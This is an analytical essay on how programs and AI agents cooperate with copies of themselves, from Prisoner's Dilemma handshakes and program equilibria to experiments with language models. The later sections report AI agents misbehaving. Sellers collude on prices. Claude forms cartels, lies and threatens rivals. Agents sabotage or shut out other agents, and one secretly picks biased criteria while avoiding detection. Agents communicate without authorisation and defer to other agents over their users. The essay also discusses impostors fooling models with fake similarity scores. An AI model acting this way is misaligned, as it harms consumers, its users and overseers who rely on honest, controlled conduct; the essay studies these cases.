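| Its copy | 598 | 598 |
| Tit-for-tat | 206 | 201 |
| Always defect | 199 | 204 |
| Impostor that passes the handshake, then defects | 201 | 206 |

Two copies lose only 2 points each in the handshake, because they both defect once. The impostor scores 5 points in the third round but then only 1 a round, and finishes with 206 instead of the 598 it could have scored by continuing to cooperate. A related program, Handshake, doesn't check for defection after the opening moves, so the same impostor would score 994 against it and Handshake would score 4.

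### The Southampton team

The most famous use of such a handshake was in a 2004 tournament that Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham ran for the 20th anniversary of Robert Axelrod's original Prisoner's Dilemma competition. According to the press report *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, each of the 223 entries played all the others. A team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 of the entries.

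The Southampton programs recognised each other by a sequence of five to ten opening moves, according to the report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is tit-for-tat the best strategy in games?* (2004). They then took the roles of "master and slave", and the slave sacrificed itself so that the master could win repeatedly. Against any other program they defected, which lowered the scores of the team's rivals. Southampton's programs took the first three places, and many of the team's other programs finished near the bottom.

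Suppose one program wins 5 points a round from each of 59 helpers on its team. It needs only about 1.6 points a round against the other 163 entries to match a rival that averages 2.5 against everyone. The team's total score suffers, because the winner and a helper earn 5 points between them each round, while two cooperators would earn 6. The sacrifice made sense only because the tournament ranked programs individually, so a high score for one was worth many low scores for the rest.

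This is yielding in the strict sense, and it required programs that differed from one another. The entries were slight variations on one theme. If all 60 had been identical, they would have needed another way to decide which of them should lose.

A handshake is less reliable if moves sometimes go wrong. If each move has a 10% chance of being reversed, a program that requires an exact match over ten moves will recognise a teammate only 35% of the time. Allowing up to two errors raises this to 93%, but it also raises the share of randomly moving strangers the program accepts from 0.1% to 5.5%. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2006) addressed this problem for the Southampton team in *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*, with codes like those engineers use to send data over unreliable connections.

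### Handshakes that nobody designed

Programs can also develop handshakes by themselves. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) compared 164 strategies in small evolving populations of up to 14 players. At each step, one player reproduced, with a probability proportional to its total score, and its offspring replaced a randomly chosen player. This continued until one strategy had taken over.

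They also trained three new strategies to take over a population, starting from half of its players. Each was a finite state machine, a list of states that each specify the next move and which state to enter after the opponent's reply. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to these lists and kept the most successful versions. Two of the three developed a handshake. One cooperates twice and then defects, while the other cooperates once and then defects twice. After the handshake, each cooperates with its copy.

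The third strategy had no handshake. It was the only one trained with noise, which reversed 1% of moves, so noise may have made a handshake less useful. But it also had eight states instead of 16 and trained in a smaller population, so noise may not be the reason.

The strategies that best resisted invasion all used handshakes, whereas the best invaders were trained to maximise their own total score. The scores of Collective Strategy, which uses a handshake, help explain this. In a population of seven, a single tit-for-tat player among six copies of Collective Strategy scores 1,206, while each copy scores 3,196. A newcomer that doesn't use the handshake therefore has little chance. But a single Collective Strategy player among six tit-for-tat players scores 1,236, while each of them scores 3,201, because no other player completes its handshake and it has provoked them all.

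Collective Strategy was still a good invader against the full range of opponents, many of which don't cooperate much. It ranked first in populations of three and eleventh in populations of seven.

These handshakes test how an opponent plays, not whether it is a copy, so three programs that weren't built to impersonate anyone still end up cooperating with the new strategies. Two older programs, Fortress3 and Fortress4, cooperate with one of the new strategies because they open similarly. Another, Prober 4, starts cooperating with the other new strategy after about 20 rounds.

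Goodman (2018) found in *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* that learning agents can also discover the Southampton team's division of roles. Two Q-learners played short repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against each other and against five simple strategies, including tit-for-tat. The highest scorer took everyone's points, and the two learners shared any winnings. They learned to identify each other in the first two rounds. The learner that would go on to win defected and then cooperated, and its partner responded by cooperating for the rest of the game while the winner defected.

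Learners from different training runs could often work together too. Goodman reports that 17 of 20 runs produced a winning pair, and that in 58% of the pairings between successful runs, the agents could still win after swapping partners. Separately trained Hanabi agents did much worse because their conventions were largely arbitrary. In Goodman's experiment, the opening moves also affected how the other five strategies would respond, so some handshakes hurt an agent's results much less than others, and separate runs tended to find the same ones.

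### Programs that read each other's code

Players could recognise a copy before the first move if they could read each other's source code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

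A simple program can sustain cooperation in a single round. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 3. If only one does, the other player faces a defector and earns at most 1. The players don't have to accept evidential reasoning for this to work, because switching to a different program causes the opponent's program to defect.

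But this cooperation is very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program is enough to make both defect. Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot, and warn that a world full of such programs would resemble a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could list other acceptable programs, but would have to choose them in advance.

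A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does. But if two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever makes a move.

### Cooperation through proof

FairBot, the program that Barasz and colleagues study, avoids this by trying to prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

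It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since both cooperating and both defecting seem consistent. Barasz and colleagues show that they cooperate, a result they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. Write A for "the first FairBot cooperates" and B for "the second FairBot cooperates". The proof goes as follows:

1. By design, the first FairBot cooperates if B is provable, and the second cooperates if A is provable.
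2. A proof of "A and B" would supply a proof of each. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, both FairBots cooperate, which makes "A and B" true.
3. The axioms are strong enough to prove step 2.
4. According to Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", they also prove the statement itself. They therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

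The proof depends only on what the programs do, so two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different languages. However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows the payoff to the program on the left.

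| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot comes close to what Binmore asked for. It takes advantage of an unconditional cooperator but cooperates with its copy and with FairBot, a different program. But Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to defining a best program of this kind.

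A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so a limited version of FairBot checks only those up to a certain length. It still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough, but programs like this are usually far too slow to be practical.

### Cooperation through simulation

Caspar Oesterheld found a way to use simulation without the endless regress. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and makes the same move the simulated opponent makes. When two copies meet, each run simulates another until one cooperates immediately, and all the earlier runs then cooperate too. With ε = 0.1, this takes ten runs of the program on average, including the first.

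To see whether an opponent can exploit this, suppose it cooperates with probability p. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and with the payoffs used here, the opponent does best to choose p = 1 as long as ε is at most 1/3. The program works much like tit-for-tat, but it uses a simulated game instead of the previous round. Unlike FairBot, it sometimes cooperates with a defector. If ε is 0.1, a constant defector averages 1.4 against the program, which averages 0.9.

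Because these programs respond to what an opponent does, they can also cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that if one player submits Oesterheld's program and the other submits a FairBot, the two programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching programs.

### A noisy measure of similarity

Agents can rarely read each other's code in full. A neural network that took another network's weights as input would also have to process at least as many numbers as it has weights. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld and colleagues, gives each agent only one number, which measures how much the two policies differ.

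In their main example, a player that cooperates gives the other 3 points, and a player that defects gives itself 1. Mutual cooperation therefore pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Each player submits a threshold θ, and its agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no more than θ. That difference is

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z,

where Z is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the difference never exceeds it, and both agents always cooperate.

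If one player lowers its threshold by d to defect more often, the two policies also become less similar. For d up to 0.5, that player's agent cooperates with probability 1 − 2d and the other agent with probability 1 − d, so the player earns 1 × 2d + 3 × (1 − d) = 3 − d.

| Threshold lowered by | Own agent cooperates | Other agent cooperates | Player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 3.00 |
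| 0.10 | 80% | 90% | 2.90 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 0.50 | 0% | 50% | 2.50 |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because the player's own agent already cooperates every time and a higher threshold only makes the other agent cooperate less. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to set a threshold of 1. In general, if cooperation gives the other player G points, a player who lowers its threshold earns G − (G − 2)d, so cooperation is stable if G is at least 2.

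There are also worse equilibria. With this noise, any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is stable, and so is any pair of thresholds at or below 0, where both agents always defect. If the noise instead follows a bell curve and G is 2, the shared threshold can't be higher than the centre of the curve, so the agents cooperate at most half the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of the folk theorem for this setting. For any outcome that gives each player more than its security level, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. This includes unfair outcomes, for which the measure has to treat two quite different policies as a match. They also prove that, with a sensible measure, the best equilibrium in certain symmetric games, including this one, gives both players the same payoff. Among other conditions, the measure must rate a policy as at least as similar to its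 own copy as to any other policy. The payoffs are equal because a player that earned less could gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

Such a number can also be treated as the chance that the opponent will follow a change in strategy. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, use it this way to define an equilibrium. A player considering a new strategy assumes that the other will adopt it too with probability b and will otherwise keep its current one. A strategy is in equilibrium with itself if, under that assumption, the player expects no gain from changing. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b = 0, and when b = 1 the players must choose the best strategy they can share.

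In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both players cooperate with probability p. The benefit of cooperating slightly more is

−(1 + p) + b(4 − p)

per unit of change. Always defecting is therefore stable if b is at most 1/4, and always cooperating is stable if b is at least 2/3. Between these values, the players cooperate with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which is 2/3 when b = 0.5. The threshold for full cooperation is slightly lower than the 5/7 found earlier, because that calculation assumed that an opponent who doesn't make the same choice makes the opposite one.

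### Whether agents can learn it

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate based on similarity. To make cooperating a complicated task, they designed a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each move is a mathematical function. One function represents full cooperation and another full defection, and the payoffs depend on how close each player's function is to these two. Each player receives −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect.

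Two networks took turns improving their own payoffs while the other stayed fixed. All 26 runs that started from random networks failed to produce cooperation, and the average payoff was −5.26. A policy that cooperates only with similar policies is the best response to its own copy, but cooperation is hard to start from random networks. They are very unlikely to use the similarity score correctly by chance, and the best response to an opponent that ignores similarity is to defect.

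The researchers therefore first trained each network on two easier tasks, doing well against its exact copy and doing well against randomly generated networks. In all 28 runs, this produced a network that cooperated when the difference was small and moved towards defection as the difference grew. When pairs of these networks then trained against each other as before, 26 of the 28 pairs remained partly cooperative. The average payoff over all 28 pairs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

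The networks cooperated almost fully before this last stage, then quickly lost part of that cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that practising against random networks doesn't prepare an agent for an opponent skilled at exploiting it. The agent may learn to cooperate with policies that aren't similar enough to its own, which lets the opponent defect a little more.

### Impostors

The theory of similarity-based cooperation assumes that the signal is credible. If an agent could always defect and still show a difference of 0, it would earn 4 against an opponent with a threshold of 1, and the opponent would earn 0.

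Suppose that a fraction f of apparent copies are impostors that always defect. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, agents that cooperate with apparent copies earn 3(1 − f) on average when they meet one, whereas they would earn 1 if they all always defected. Cooperating is therefore better for the real copies as a group if fewer than two thirds of apparent copies are fake. But the impostors earn 5(1 − f) + f, which is always more than the cooperators earn, so they will spread if successful strategies become more common.

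Reading an opponent's source code protects an agent from impostors only if the agent can check that the opponent will run that code. Otherwise, the opponent could display FairBot's code and run a program that always defects. A similarity score usually comes from a sample of behaviour, so an impostor can answer every test question as a copy would and then defect in the actual game.

Language models may be easily misled by claims that an opponent is similar to them. Kundu and colleagues gave models a score for their similarity to their opponent in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and most cooperated more as the score rose. In some tests, the prompt explained that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which have no bearing on how an opponent will play. Of the five models tested, one defected almost regardless of the score, and two cooperated based on these meaningless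 scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised the scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

The researchers also let models judge similarity for themselves. On a set of very difficult exam questions, the models' answers differed so much that a score based on agreement led them to defect almost every time. Their average payoff was 1.02, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When each model instead scored their similarity after reading the other's answers and reasoning, it judged the two to be much more alike, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. Overestimating their similarity helped both players here, but the result also suggests that an impostor could get a model to cooperate by explaining its answers in a familiar way. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could manipulate deployed agents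 with fabricated scores, and advise against relying on signals that an agent can't verify.

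## What language models do against copies of themselves

Two instances of a language model have the same weights, but usually their only evidence of this is the prompt, which can be false. If both cooperate, they may have reasoned that cooperating with a copy leads to a better result. But the prompt's wording might also lead them to cooperate with any opponent, or they might respond to the same text in the same way, whether or not matching moves help them. Few experiments distinguish between these explanations.

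### What changes when a model reads its own name

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had language models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, both players receive 10 points and choose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6 and the players split it equally, so a player who contributes C points when the total contribution is T earns

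(10 − C) + 1.6T/2.

If both players contribute everything, each earns 16, and if neither contributes, each earns 10. But a player gets back only 0.8 of each point it contributes, so if the other's choice is fixed, it earns the most by contributing nothing. By the argument from identical choices, a player deciding between everything and nothing should contribute everything if the probability that the other makes the same choice is above 5/8.

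In half the games, each model's prompt described its opponent as "another AI agent". In the other half, the prompt called the opponent by the model's own name, so GPT-4o's prompt named GPT-4o as the opponent. Each model also received an instruction to prioritise collective welfare, an instruction to prioritise its own payoff, or only the rules. These three options for each player made nine combinations, and each pair of models played 100 games of each combination under each description of the opponent.

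The table shows how much the average contribution changed when the prompt gave the model's own name as its opponent's, in games where both players had the same instruction. In the first two studies, that name was false because GPT-4o actually played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B.

| Model | Study 1, collective | Study 1, selfish | Study 2, collective | Study 2, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
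| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In Study 1, the name lowered contributions under the collective instruction and raised them under the selfish one. According to one passage in the paper, the selfish pairs also contributed less, but this must be a mistake, because the paper's table and summary both show them contributing more. When both models were given only the rules, the name raised contributions by about half a point at most.

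A gap of two to three points appeared in the first round in every model except Llama 4, before the models had seen any of their opponent's moves, so the name itself changed what they did. The direction of the change is harder to explain. Selfish players might contribute more because they expect a copy to do the same, but that doesn't explain why collective players would contribute less. Long and Teplica suggest that the collective players may have become wary of defection. They also note that the models seldom mentioned playing against themselves, though some wrote that both players had similar reasoning abilities.

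Alternatively, the name may have weakened the effect of the instructions, since both kinds of player moved towards the middle. When GPT-4o had the collective instruction and Sonnet 4 the selfish one, GPT-4o contributed 2.04 points less under its own name and Sonnet 4 contributed 3.85 more.

The prompts in Study 1 repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round, and Sonnet 4 sometimes treated the repetition as a hint. Its reasoning mentioned a "reminder" in 41 rounds, all with its own name in the prompt, and in one game it counted seven reminders. For Study 2, Long and Teplica had another model reword the prompts, stopped repeating the rules, and no longer asked for reasoning before each move. The effects in the table shrank to about 0.6 points or less, and some changed direction.

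Study 2 changed several things at once, so it can't show which change produced the larger effects. But the claim about the opponent was the same in both studies. If the models had been acting on a settled view of how to treat a copy, the results should have been more alike.

### Four real copies

In Study 3, four instances of the same model played each other, all with the same instruction. Long and Teplica ran 50 games for each instruction and each description of the opponents. The table shows how contributions changed when the prompt identified the opponents by the model's own name, which was true in this study.

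| Model | Collective | Rules only | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to 2.5 points more | More in the first half | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Up to 1.5 points more | No significant change | Less after the first five rounds |
| Qwen3 235B | More in the first five rounds | No significant change | Up to 2.5 points more |
| GPT-4o | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

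Long and Teplica count seven of the 12 differences as significant, but their descriptions of the individual results support only six. For three of the four models, the name now raised contributions under the collective instruction, the opposite of its effect in Study 1.

The models faced copies under both descriptions, so the comparison again measures only the effect of the name, not whether the models recognised real copies. The larger group may also have changed the incentives. If the multiplier stayed at 1.6, a player got back 0.4 of each point it contributed instead of 0.8. To find out whether copies treat each other differently, researchers would need to run mixed groups of four models with the same prompts.

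### Cooperation that depends on a word

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) compared how models play against copies of themselves with how they play against other opponents. They used four open models from 2024: Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (32 and 72 billion). Each pair played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

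When the prompt asked only for a move, copies of the three larger models cooperated in every round. Copies of the smallest model almost always defected. The larger models also cooperated in every round with each other, even when one was a Llama and the other a Qwen, so their cooperation didn't depend on facing a copy. Against the smallest model they soon switched to defecting, which required no sophisticated strategy.

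Asking the models to reason step by step made them cooperate less, the opposite of what Hofstadter would have hoped for. Copies of Llama 70B defected almost every time, and the two Qwen models also moved most of the way to mutual defection on average, though their results varied widely between runs. If the copies had been cooperating because they expected to choose alike, reasoning should have let them spell out that argument.

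Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the prompt in stages but kept the game's structure the same. The table shows how often the first player cooperated with its copy.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Describes a neutral task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Also rescales the payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
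| Also calls the moves Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models' near-total cooperation ended when the researchers renamed "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square". The smallest model, which had seemed to defect consistently, cooperated much more once the prompt no longer named the game. The researchers also generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. In the six that were social dilemmas, the larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

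The researchers looked for the cause inside the smallest model. A network processes its input in layers, and they converted the model's state after each layer into a provisional choice between the two moves. Through the first three quarters of the layers, the model favoured defecting. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95% near the end, and the final layer reduced it to 39%. With Circle and Square, this late rise disappeared. The same pattern appeared in a version of the model without instruction training, so instruction training didn't create it.

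Lekeas and Stamatopoulos moved the probability of cooperating from 0% to about 93% by setting one component of the network's state at a single layer. This is good evidence that the component affects the choice in this model. They also claim that the size of the final layer's correction matches how much different models cooperate when they reason first, but they misread their measure of cooperation. It gives the distance from equilibrium, where 0 means constant defection and 2 means constant cooperation. They treat Llama 70B's score of 0.00 as full cooperation when it means constant defection, so the match doesn't hold.

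Newer models still tend to cooperate. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four models from three providers in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. A model with a general bias towards cooperation would also cooperate with a copy of itself, without any reasoning about copies.

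### Whether models cooperate more with their copies

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models in ten cooperation games. Sixteen of them also played one another, and most cooperated with other models about as often as with their own copies, or less.

This could mean that some models favour their copies, but ordinary reciprocity would produce the same pattern. A reciprocator always cooperates with its copy, but if half of the other models defect, it cooperates with only half of them. Some models in the study behave like this. Anthropic's most advanced models always cooperated with a program that always cooperates, and cooperated much less with one that always defects.

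In Hanabi, playing with a different model also seems to harm language models less than it harmed the agents Hu and colleagues trained by self-play. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports average scores of 14.9 for teams of Grok 3 Mini and 11.3 for teams of o4-mini. When one Grok 3 Mini agent joined a team of o4-mini agents, the score was between those two averages.

The language models probably have fewer private conventions to lose, because they learned to play from human text rather than from games with a copy. They also start from a much lower score than the self-play agents. The test covered only one pair of models, and its results are preliminary.

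### Copies on opposing sides

Copies also compete in Werewolf, a game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the majority try to identify them. *SocialGym* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models, but only 37% against copies of itself.

GPT-5-mini may be good at playing the majority in general, rather than at seeing through its own lies. If so, it would do as well against a different model's werewolves. The paper notes that results between copies reflect both the balance of the game and the model's skill on each side. Werewolves did better in games between copies of other models, winning 67% with Qwen3-32B and 77% with GPT-4o-mini. A fairer test would have GPT-5-mini's majority also play equally skilled werewolves from another model, to see whether it catches its own copies more often.

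Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied a simpler contest, matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time, at random. The larger models came close to this frequency by switching back and forth, which an opponent could easily predict. In games between different larger models, the player in the first seat gained as many as 64 points over 50 rounds. In some runs, one player won every round and the other never adapted. So a player can show heads and tails equally often and still play very badly.

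### When copies need to choose differently

Reasoning alike helps copies when they need to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that models can benefit somewhat from knowing that they share an identity in games such as stag hunt, where both players do best if both choose the more ambitious of two options. In games such as Chicken, where the players need to choose differently, this knowledge doesn't help and can make the results worse, because both copies tend to make the same choice. The same thing happened with some models in Battle of the Sexes.

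In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to attend the same event, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that when the prompt asked only for a move, copies of three of their four models almost always settled on the opera, the first player's preference. The second player's prompt showed that it would earn more from football, so the second copy may appear to yield.

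But the prompt also listed the opera first, and both copies may have chosen the first option for that reason. Changing the order would show which explanation is right. When the prompt asked for reasoning, the copy in the second seat started to press for football, and the pairs coordinated less well. Its earlier acceptance of the opera was therefore not a considered decision to give way.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of instances of Claude, the company's language model, behaving alike in unwanted ways. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a computer game gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs, and they all kept submitting requests as fast as they could. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted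 117 jobs.

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards.

The argument from identical choices favors cooperation in this situation. The agents' choices matched, but they don't seem to have taken this into account. If they knew when the game would end, they may instead have reasoned backwards from the last round, which would also lead them all to defect.

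### How copies divide up work

Communication can help copies take different roles. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects, and let them talk on a shared forum. They began to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Together they found 266 flaws, whereas agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21.

The group also processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were in code outside the areas the separate agents were assigned to search. Within those areas, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per unit of text processed. The experiment shows that identical agents can divide up work themselves, but the advantage over assigning it to them is much smaller than the difference in total flaws found.

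The agents had more trouble when their work overlapped. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together. Groups of the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed many changes to the same files but merged few of them into the finished program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged more, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while working extensively on shared files.

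Giving the agents set roles, or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference. Roles solve the problem well in Chicken because they specify the move, but an agent named "artistic director" still has to decide what to do about everyone else's files.

Copies may also fail to share what they know. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and each agent also knew some of the facts that favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. The agents in each group had no conflict of interest. Human groups make the same mistake, so it isn't unique to copies.

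### Sellers that avoid a price war

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a market where they sold the same product and paid the same wholesale price. Each had instructions to maximise its own profit. In such a market, called Bertrand competition, buyers choose the cheapest seller, so each seller has an incentive to keep slightly undercutting the others until almost no profit is left.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all had the same costs and that a price war would hurt everyone's margins. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues took far longer to start colluding.

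This is much better evidence of strategy than two copies naming the same price, because the agents identified a shared interest and made an agreement that served it. Their prompt included an instruction to seek profit but none to collude. However, any sellers that understood the market and could talk privately might have made the same agreement, even if they weren't copies.

After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by matching prices to the penny on a public listings board. Their similarity could explain more of the collusion here than when they could communicate directly, because agents with the same costs, instructions and weights may calculate similar prices without any plan to punish undercutting. Repeating the forced price cut that Calvano and colleagues used could test whether the agents punish undercutting. Replacing one seller with a different model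 would test whether the price matching depends on the sellers being copies.

Training, and not just market incentives, can also make agents more willing to collude. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes Claude forming illegal cartels, lying and threatening rivals in a business simulation. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

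### Copies with incompatible tasks

In the experiment closest to Chicken, Anthropic gave three instances of one model tasks that couldn't all succeed. All three had to convert the same Python program, each into a different language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

Every model soon treated the others as deliberate opponents, and the agents began to sabotage one another. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

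| Ending | What happened | Closest choice in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out | One stands firm and removes the others' choice |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up | The others yield |
| Truce | All agreed on how to end the conflict | They settle on a joint plan |
| Not settled | The conflict continued until time ran out | Nobody yields |

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. All the models faced copies of themselves and had the same kinds of task, so shared weights and task wording can't explain the difference. Anthropic thinks the older models kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents wanted.

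The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes, one agent won by force and reversed what it had done, and the agents then agreed to a truce. Anthropic observes that Mythos models often shut out the other agents before resolving the conflict productively. A more capable agent can be faster both at reaching a settlement and at winning by force.

In many truces, the agents apologised, undid the damage and asked a human to decide. Unlike the agreements in the pricing game, these truces didn't serve all the agents' goals, because their instructions conflicted and no outcome could satisfy them all. Asking a human is probably the best response, since none of the agents had the authority to decide whose instruction should take priority.

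In several episodes, however, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by agreeing to compare how well the program ran in each language and let the winner keep it. The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost to the one working in Rust and yielded in the strict sense, giving up what their users had asked for.

The contest worked like the shared random signal in Chicken, because it gave the agents a public result that determined what each of them should do. But it was less fair than a coin toss, because the Rust agent had looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and had warned itself not to get caught doing so.

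It's less clear that being copies helped. The three agents had different target languages, so unlike identical players in Chicken, they could already be told apart. Similar reasoning may have made it easier to propose a rule that the others would accept, but it may also explain why all three began by suspecting the others. Anthropic compared different models, but each group consisted of copies of one model. Testing a group of three different models would show whether copies find a truce more easily.

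### Why some agents gave up their own scores

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 some OpenAI agents gave up their own scores on a test to help a group of other agents. About 95% of the agents were instances of one unreleased research model, but each had its own task and score.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI trained the model with pooled rewards, as it did with OpenAI Five. An agent that learned to make sacrifices this way might keep making them in a test with separate rewards.

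By the condition given earlier for pooled rewards, almost all rewards would have to be pooled if the training groups were large. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of passing and can give it up to raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. The group gains one expected pass and loses 0.3, but the sacrifice increases the agent's own expected reward only if at least 98% of rewards are pooled. In a group of five with the same total gain and loss, 69% is enough.

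The other explanation is that the agents were following instructions. Developers train models to work as subagents, which carry out tasks that a coordinating agent assigns. A subagent can succeed by doing what the coordinator asks, without judging whether the request is good for the group. If a model learns this habit too broadly, it may treat any agent's request as an instruction, even when complying could lower its own score.

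The evidence that OpenAI trained its models to work together is more direct than the evidence that it pooled the rewards of agents with separate tasks. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it trains agents working on the same task to communicate, and that it believes their unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this training. It also found that its agents weren't careful enough about whom they worked with. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks subagent training played an important role in making agents defer to others, and notes that developers have publicly described no other kind of multi-agent training.

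The agents' behaviour partly fits this account. Some gave up their scores after other agents recruited them and pressed them to keep a promise, and one wrote that it should "obey collective". OpenAI describes an agent that had doubts about an action but went ahead after another agent gave it permission. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents may have taken such requests as instructions, but their investigation did not cover the cause in training.

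But some agents offered help that nobody had asked for, and described it as altruistic. Another agent weighed an experiment's value to the group against the risk to its own task, and decided against the experiment. An agent that only obeyed requests wouldn't need to make this comparison. An agent could learn to make it from pooled rewards, but also from human writing about teamwork, which the model had presumably read in training.

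Many of the agents also believed that they had already lost their chance of a good score. They had little or nothing to lose by the sacrifice, so even slight pooling or a weak tendency to follow requests would be enough to explain it. The agents that still had a real chance of passing are better evidence, and at least some of them also took risks for the group.

Self-interest explains a lot of the cooperation that didn't involve a sacrifice. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the group's largest project. Agents could give more than one reason. Of the 100, 97 were interested in how the test was scored, which could help them pass, while 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent and 21 mentioned helping others or returning a favour. The researchers didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and they warn that the model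 often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, so the agents may appear more generous than they were.

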